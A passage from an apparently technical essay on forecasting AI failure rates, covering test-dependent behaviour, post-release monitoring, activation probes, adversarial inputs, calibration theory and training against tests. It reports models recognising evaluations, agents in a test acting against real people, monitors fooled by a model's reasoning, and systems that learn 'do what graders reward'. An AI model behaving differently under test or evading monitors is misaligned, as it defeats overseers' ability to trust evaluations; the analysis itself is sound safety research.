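It is hard to know whether a test has achieved this. Counting the responses in which a model mentions a test is not enough, because a model can distinguish tests from use without saying so. Real conversations also come from the past, so they cannot contain situations that arise only when a more capable system has new options, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiles. In the July incident, real internet access made the test more like real use, but also let the agents act against real people. AISI responded by tightening network controls,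 which makes tests safer but may also make them easier to recognise.

### Monitoring after release

Results from use have different probabilities under the two hypotheses, so they can distinguish between them directly. If the system is test-dependent, it fails on one request in five in use. Twenty uses without a failure reduce the assessor's 5% credence in test dependence to about 0.06%, and a single failure raises it to near certainty.

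The objection to monitoring is that users suffer any failures, and reviewers have to notice them. Suppose reviewers notice only 1% of failures. A test-dependent system then produces visible failures on 0.2% of requests, the same rate as in tests when it recognises 99% of the tests. It again takes about 1,500 uses without a visible failure to cut the odds that the system is test-dependent twentyfold, and a test-dependent system would have failed about 300 times by then. If reviewers always miss the kind of failure that occurs only in use, monitoring doesn't change the odds.

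Automated monitors can make the same mistakes as the model they monitor. When Anthropic tested whether several monitors would have caught its incidents, its new live blocking monitors reliably detected the behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless.

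### Evidence from inside the model

Two systems that give the same answers in every test may still compute them differently. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes adding internal activations to the evidence. This restores identifiability if the hypotheses assign different probabilities to the activations, even though they assign the same ones to the answers.

Researchers can already use a model's activations to tell tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5. On a separate set of test questions, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no verbal sign that the model was aware of being tested. The probe's score for a prompt was almost unrelated to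 whether the response mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19.

Such a signal does little to separate reliable systems from test-dependent ones, because if almost every model carries it, finding it in another model has a likelihood ratio near 1. Its absence would be strong evidence against test dependence, since a system cannot respond to a setting it has no information about. But a probe that finds nothing does not prove the information is absent, because the model might represent it in a form the probe cannot read.

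Changing the signal and observing the result is more informative. Nayan and colleagues did this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by shifting its activations along the direction that separates tests from use. Its compliance with harmful requests changed by 7.5 percentage points, while shifts in random directions had no such effect. The model became safer when they pushed it towards "use" and less safe when they pushed it towards "test", the opposite of what we would expect under test dependence. This is good evidence that the signal can affect behaviour in one fairly small model. The result may not hold more widely, because an artificial shift could put the model in a state that never occurs in real use. Heidari and colleagues found that large shifts can degrade a model's responses or leave them empty.

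### Priors that favour simpler hypotheses

An assessor can also favor one hypothesis before seeing any data. Test dependence seems to need a longer description than reliability, because it adds a condition about tests. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, as in Solomonoff's approach, a condition that takes about four bits gives test dependence the 5% credence used in the running example. Lowering the predicted failure rate in use to one in 100,000 would take a condition of about 14 bits. The forecast depends on the length of this condition's description, which nobody knows how to measure.

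Goodman's example adds to the problem by showing that which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language. "Grue" seems complicated because its definition mentions a date. But someone could start with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps green and blue, and would then need a date to define "green". If the hypotheses were identifiable, data would eventually outweigh the choice of language. Here the test results never favour either hypothesis, so the choice of language has a permanent effect.

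Santos-Grueiro objects on more practical grounds that a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning was enough to make a language model's behaviour depend on whether a test was announced. This result weakens the claim that training strongly resists such conditions, but it does not refute a preference for simplicity, because the training examples explicitly rewarded the dependence.

Reliability also may not be the simpler hypothesis once we take training into account. Developers reward behaviour that their graders score well, and "do what graders reward" is a short rule. It predicts good results wherever graders check the system's behaviour, but makes no definite prediction elsewhere.

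## Failure rates shaped by an opponent

Unlike ordinary users, someone trying to break a system chooses requests to make it fail, and may also know what failure rate the assessor predicts. A developer who wants a good report may influence the test results. Choosing requests, reacting to predictions and influencing test results affect convergence in different ways.

### Choosing the inputs

An opponent can ignore the ordinary context mix and send requests only from the context where the system fails most. The rate that matters is then

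$$\theta_{\text{worst}} = \max_{c}\,\theta_c,$$

where *c* ranges over the contexts that the opponent can reach.

The average failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to this maximum. If a context makes up a share *w* of ordinary requests and the overall failure rate is *θ*, the rate in that context can be as high as *θ*/*w*, or 100% if that is lower. For example, a service that fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests could fail every time in a context that accounts for one request in a million, and those failures would add only 0.0001 percentage points to the average. A random sample of 100,000 ordinary requests would have about a 90% chance of including none from that context.

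Testing each context separately bounds the worst failure rate, but it takes many trials. Suppose a system passes 1,000 trials in each of 1,000 contexts. If its average failure rate over those contexts were above three in a million, the chance of passing every trial would be below 5%. For the worst context, the same reasoning excludes only rates above 0.3%, a thousand times as high. The results give no bound for an untested context.

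An opponent can also try more than once. If each attempt independently causes a failure with chance *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the chance of failure per attempt must be no more than about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, an assessor would need about 300,000 trials of the opponent's own method without a failure to support a rate that low.

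These figures assume a known rate and independent attempts. A deterministic program gives the same answer to the same request, so an opponent gains nothing by repeating a request that did not work but can repeat one that did and succeed every time. Suppose an opponent tries new requests and gets the first failure on the thousandth. An assessor with a uniform prior and a constant-chance model forecasts a 0.2% chance of failure on the next attempt. If the opponent resends the request that caused the failure, the system is certain to fail again.

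If the opponent uses one fixed method, the attempts can still be i.i.d., and the posterior then converges on the failure rate under that method. Kaur stresses that this rate depends on the model and also on how the tester elicits failures, which opponents the test is meant to represent, and the rules for sampling and scoring. A more skilful opponent may therefore produce a much higher failure rate in the same model. If the opponent learns from each attempt, the chance of failure changes as attempts accumulate, and a posterior that assumes a constant chance lags behind it.

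### Reacting to the forecasts

Some opponents can also see the assessor's forecasts. The usual standard for forecasts in this setting is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, about 1% of the trials given a 1% chance of failure do fail, and likewise for every other forecast.

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that coherent forecasters are certain of their own calibration. Before each trial *i*, the forecaster announces *p*ᵢ, the credence in a failure given everything known so far. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the trial fails and 0 otherwise. Someone then selects trials for checking, where *ξ*ᵢ is 1 for a selected trial and 0 for the rest. The selection can follow any rule that uses only information available before the trial, such as "forecasts near 1%" or "trials that follow a failure". If *ν*ₖ is the number of trials selected up to trial *k*, and it grows without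 limit, then

$$\frac{1}{\nu_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\xi_i\,(y_i - p_i)\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own prior.

The proof relies on forecasters expecting an error of zero on each trial, whatever has happened before. Dawid divides each selected error by the number of trials selected so far and adds up the results. This sum is a martingale whose expected square never exceeds ¼(1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …), or about 0.41, so the sum converges. The average of the selected errors then tends to zero by Kronecker's lemma.

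The theorem does not require i.i.d. trials, but it does require feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without feedback, forecasters expect to be calibrated on exchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. For example, someone who gives equal credence to failure rates of 0% and 2% and never learns any results will forecast 1% every time. That person is certain that the long-run frequency will be 0% or 2%, and therefore that the forecasts will be miscalibrated.

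Dawid was troubled by his theorem, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and it seems unreasonable for a forecaster to give this possibility no credence. He recommended that people treat their own credences like an outside statistical system and change them when they perform badly, though he admitted that this would be incoherent. The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that no finite record contradicts a claim about a limit. He added that the theorem requires a prior that already includes the forecaster's response to every possible record, and that no real person could work out such a prior.

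Dawid left open whether a prior could be calibrated on every sequence, not only on those to which it assigns high probability. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. In his construction, the true chance depends on the forecast. For a forecast *x* of up to 50%, the chance is *x* + 1/2, and for a higher forecast it is 1 − *x*. A forecast of 10% therefore leads to a chance of 60%, and a forecast of 70% to a chance of 30%. No forecast equals the resulting chance, so the frequencies never match the forecasts.

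Dawid replied with a simpler version, the snow example described earlier. Here, the system fails whenever the forecast probability of failure is below 50% and succeeds otherwise. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, presents this as a game against nature. Forecasts below 50% are too low by more than 50 percentage points on average, and the other forecasts are too high by at least 50 points. At least one of these groups contains infinitely many forecasts, so the forecaster is never calibrated.

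An assessor with a uniform prior over constant failure rates would produce the following forecasts against this opponent.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of failure | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Result | success | failure | success | failure | success | failure |

The results alternate between success and failure. The posterior concentrates on 50%, which is also the overall failure rate, so pooling all forecasts near 50% reveals no error. But the system always fails after a forecast below 50% and never fails after a forecast of exactly 50%.

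A real opponent usually has less control, because attacks can only move a system's chance of failure within a limited range. Even so, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose an opponent attacks only when the forecast is below 1%, perhaps because the operator then drops an extra check. If the system fails on 20% of requests under attack and 0.1% otherwise, every forecast below 1% is far too low, and every forecast of 1% or more is at least ten times too high. But if attacks raised the rate only to 0.5%, a forecast of 0.5% would be correct. A low worst-case rate therefore also limits how far an opponent can mislead a forecaster.

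### Randomised forecasts

Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can succeed against an opponent by choosing forecasts partly at random. With the right method, the forecasts become calibrated on any sequence of results.

As Belot notes, randomising helps only if the opponent must commit to a result before seeing the forecast drawn. In the version that *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) calls classical, the opponent is an "adaptive adversary", which can respond to earlier rounds but not to the current draw.

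Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%. The opponent can no longer arrange for failures to follow only the lower forecast, so in the long run failures are about equally frequent after both. If that frequency is near 50%, both forecasts are nearly right; otherwise, the forecaster can move the pair up or down. It is hard to do this well enough at every level to be sure of calibration.

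Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, proves that a suitable method exists, but the proof does not construct one. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could announce the true chance each time. Hart limits the number of rounds and the possible forecasts, which turns the problem into a finite game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player of such a game who has a good reply to every strategy of the other player also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.

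Hart's proof also shows that *N*³ trials are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/*N*. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point this way takes a million trials, and 0.1 points takes a billion. This guarantee is weak when failures are rare, because an error of one point could hide the difference between a system that never fails and one that fails on 1% of requests.

Coarse forecasts limit accuracy further. In *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, V'yugin (2008) considers forecasters who randomise only over values at least *Δ* apart. An opponent who knows the probability of each possible forecast can then repeatedly push the average error for one group of forecasts, either those above 50% or the rest, back to at least about *Δ*/4. If forecasts are in whole percentages, that is about a quarter of a percentage point.

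A forecaster can avoid randomising by accepting a more lenient standard that lets errors at nearly equal forecasts cancel. One such standard uses the calibration distance, the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. In the alternating example, changing every forecast to exactly 50% would achieve this, and the changes would total only about 3.3 over a million trials. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) cites a deterministic method from 2025 that keeps the distance to at most 2√*n* + 1 on every record of *n* trials. For a million trials, this limit averages 0.2 percentage points per trial.

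Ji and Gu prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their opponent tracks the forecaster's total error. When failures have been more frequent than forecast, the opponent makes further failures more likely. The forecaster must then forecast a chance even higher than the raised one to offset the earlier error, and a second check detects that exaggeration. If the total error becomes large anyway, the opponent stops randomising and repeats one result until the end, so the error cannot shrink. The same lower bound holds if the opponent fixes the whole sequence in advance, knowing only the forecaster's method.

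### What calibration leaves unknown

Someone who forecasts 50% on every trial of the alternating record is calibrated, and so is someone who predicts each result with certainty. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use the same example with rain to show that calibration does not indicate expertise. They recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and results. It splits into two parts:

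$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration score} + \text{refinement score}.$$

The calibration score measures how far each forecast lies from the frequency of failure on the trials given that forecast. The refinement score measures how much the results vary among those trials. Both forecasters have a calibration score of zero on an even number of trials, but the one who always says 50% has a refinement score of 0.25 and the other has zero.

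The difference can be hard to see when failures are rare. The service in the earlier example fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 5% of unusual ones, and receives nine routine requests for every unusual one. A forecaster who says 0.59% for every request is calibrated, and so is one who gives each kind of request its own rate. Their expected Brier scores are 0.00587 and 0.00565, which differ by less than 4%, although only the second forecaster shows that unusual requests are 50 times as likely to fail as routine ones.

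Foster and Hart also show how to correct a miscalibrated forecaster without losing what the forecaster knows. Each time the forecaster announces a value, the assessor replaces it with the frequency of failure on earlier trials that received the same value. For example, if 2% of the trials that a vendor forecast at 0.1% have failed so far, the assessor replaces the next 0.1% forecast with 2%. On any sequence, this procedure eventually lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score.

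Calibration does have a practical benefit for people who always take the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, define these people's regret as how much better they could have done by choosing a different fixed action for each forecast value. With calibrated forecasts, average regret tends to zero for all bounded utilities at once. Suppose an operator skips human review whenever the forecast is below 1%. If the forecasts are calibrated, failures among a large number of unreviewed outputs will be about as rare as forecast. But calibration does not determine how many forecasts will be that low or show that the next unreviewed output is safe.

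A regulator may want to know whether a forecaster is informed. Pomatto and colleagues study tests in which a self-proclaimed expert announces a complete probability assignment over all future results, which the tester then compares with what happens. If the expert may announce any assignment, including merely finitely additive ones, an uninformed expert can pass any test that honest experts expect to pass, with nearly the same probability, by choosing an assignment at random in a suitable way. A better test is possible if experts are restricted to assignments that merge with every compatible one, as all countably additive assignments do. Under this test, for any strategy that randomises over finitely many options, some finite record of results would expose the expert as uninformed. The improvement is modest because such a record may never occur.

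### Putnam's argument against a universal learner

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a construction like Oakes and Dawid's against Rudolf Carnap's project of finding a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reduces the argument to two conditions on a universal learning rule. The rule's forecasts should converge to the correct ones on every sequence a computer program can generate, and a program should be able to calculate the rule's forecasts.

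No rule satisfies both conditions. For any computable rule, someone can write a program that calculates the rule's forecast for each trial and outputs a result to which the rule gives at most 50% probability. The resulting sequence is computable because a program generates it.

Oakes, Dawid and Putnam all make a forecaster fail by using its own forecasts to decide what happens next. Dawid and Oakes conclude that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. Putnam also argues that the sequence can follow a pattern that another program could predict perfectly but the forecaster will never learn.

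Randomising helps with calibration but does not avoid Putnam's conclusion. The program can use the rule's average forecast to pick a result that the average gives a probability of at most 50%. The rule may be calibrated, but it still does not learn to predict the sequence.

For a Bayesian, this means that no computable prior gives positive credence to every computable process. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude more broadly that Bayesians cannot include every possible truth in their priors, even in theory. Solomonoff's prior covers all computable processes only because no program can calculate it exactly. An opponent with a copy of the assessor's software and enough control over the results could therefore produce a computable pattern that the software never learns.

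### Choosing the best of several systems

A developer can make a system look more reliable than it is by testing several and presenting only the one that did best. Suppose a developer tests 20 systems on 100 requests each and releases the one with the fewest failures. If all 20 really fail on 5% of requests, the released system will have about 1.4 failures on average, an apparent failure rate of 1.4%.

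This selection does not mislead an assessor who has the right prior and sees all the results. Let *D* be the full set of test results, *θ* the failure rates of all the systems, and *S* the fact that the developer chose a particular system. The choice depends on the failure rates only through the results, so P(*S* | *D*, *θ*) equals P(*S* | *D*), and

$$P(\theta \mid D, S) = \frac{P(S \mid D,\theta)\,P(\theta \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = P(\theta \mid D).$$

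Once the assessor knows the results, the developer's choice adds no information about the failure rates, however many systems took part, so the assessor needs no separate penalty for selection.

The estimate depends heavily on the prior, however. If the assessor knows that systems of this type fail on about 5% of requests, they will attribute the winner's score to luck. An assessor who gives every system its own uniform prior will expect the winner to fail about 2.4% of the time, less than half the true rate. Independent uniform priors make it extremely improbable that 20 failure rates would all be so close together. A hierarchical model would do better, because the 20 scores vary around 5% about as much as they would by chance alone, which suggests that the systems hardly differ.

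Selection misleads when it hides relevant results. Suppose the developer runs 20 such tests on a single system and reports only the best. With a true failure rate of 5%, the probability of exactly one failure in one run of 100 is about 3%, while the probability that the best of 20 runs has exactly one is about 42%. An assessor who knows about the other runs can use 42% as the likelihood, but one who doesn't will treat the report as much stronger evidence of a low failure rate than it is.

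### Training against the test

Training on the test requests causes a different problem. Suppose a system fails on 25 of 500 test requests, and the developer trains it on those 25 until it handles them correctly. If the training fixes nothing else, the system passes all 500 requests on a second attempt but still fails on about 5% of requests in use. An assessor who starts from a uniform prior and counts the second attempt as 500 fresh trials will expect a failure rate of 0.2%.

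If a developer trains a system on the test requests until every one succeeds, those requests are no longer exchangeable with requests in use. Before the training, a test request and a later request from the same mix were equally likely to produce a failure. Afterwards, the system has been trained on the correct answer to the test request but not to the later one. A clean test record is then certain whatever the failure rate in use, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

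The training may also have removed many failures in use. To find out how many, the developer would need to test the system on fresh requests from the same mix rather than repeat the old test. If the system still failed on 5% of such requests, the probability of 500 successes in 500 requests would be less than one in 100 billion. Once the developer trains on the fresh requests, they can no longer be used to measure the remaining failures either.

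One of Kaur's three conditions for a safety evaluation is that passing must be evidence of an underlying safety property and not of "having learned to pass". Medicine has a similar condition for surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome doctors care about. A surrogate supports a claim only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned. Training a system on test requests can improve its test score without improving the outcome the test stands in for.

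Selection alone would rarely produce such a misleading score. Among independently varying systems that each fail on 5% of requests, about one in 140 billion would pass all 500 by luck. Training can produce the same score with one system because its changes are based on the system's failures on particular requests.

A model that recognises tests can cause a similar problem even without training on the test requests. Kaur points out that if the model adopts one policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the tests combined can provide no more information about its safety than that policy does.

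### A guarantee that needs no chances

One guarantee for Bayesian forecasts holds whatever an opponent does, because it requires no assumption about how the results arise. It concerns log loss, which is −ln of the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. Forecasting a 50% chance of failure gives a loss of 0.693 nats whether the system fails or succeeds, while forecasting a 0.1% chance gives a loss of 6.9 nats if it fails and almost zero if it succeeds.

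Let *w*ᵢ be the prior weight of hypothesis *H*ᵢ on a countable list. The Bayesian mixture gives a record *x* the probability

$$P(x) = \sum_j w_j H_j(x) \;\ge\; w_i H_i(x),$$

because leaving out the other terms of the sum cannot increase it. Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\ln P(x) \;\le\; -\ln H_i(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The probability of a record is the product of the forecasts for its successive results, so −ln *P*(*x*) is the mixture's total log loss. On any record, of any length, the mixture therefore loses at most ln(1/*w*ᵢ) more than hypothesis *H*ᵢ does. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in 1,000, the difference is at most 6.9 nats in total, even over a billion trials. The merging theorem relied on the same inequality but required the true process to have positive prior credence, whereas this bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true.

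Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach held that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but that one might show it succeeds if any method does. The mixture does something similar for the methods on its list. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, similarly shows, without assuming chances, that two successful forecasters agree on each individual sequence.

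Under the bound, considering more hypotheses adds little to the total loss. On a million alternating results, an assessor with a uniform prior over constant rates loses about 693,154 nats. If the assessor had given a prior weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that successes and failures alternate, the total loss would have been at most 13.8 nats.

An opponent who reacts to the forecasts would not keep alternating after that change. Against any mixture, the opponent can keep producing a result that the mixture considers at most 50% likely, so the mixture loses at least 693,147 nats over a million trials. By the bound, the mixture loses at most 14 nats more than any hypothesis with a weight of at least one in a million, so every such hypothesis must lose at least 693,133 nats on the same record.

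The guarantee is therefore relative, and a mixture can do nearly as well as its best hypothesis and still be useless. Suppose an assessor spreads credence equally over constant failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and an opponent makes every request fail. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of the 10% hypothesis by at most 1.1 nats, but it never forecasts more than a 10% chance of failure, even though every request fails.

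A low log loss also does not mean that the system is reliable. If the assessor added the hypothesis that every request fails, with a weight of one in 1,000, the mixture's total log loss on this record would be at most 6.9 nats. It would soon predict failures almost perfectly, but the failure rate would still be 100%.

The bound also compares forecasts only on the record that occurred, but when an opponent reacts to the forecasts, different forecasts could have produced a different record. In the earlier example, the opponent attacks only when the forecast is below 1%, so an assessor who always forecast 1% would have prevented every attack and kept the failure rate at 0.1%. An assessor can therefore have low regret on a record full of attacks that different forecasts would have prevented.
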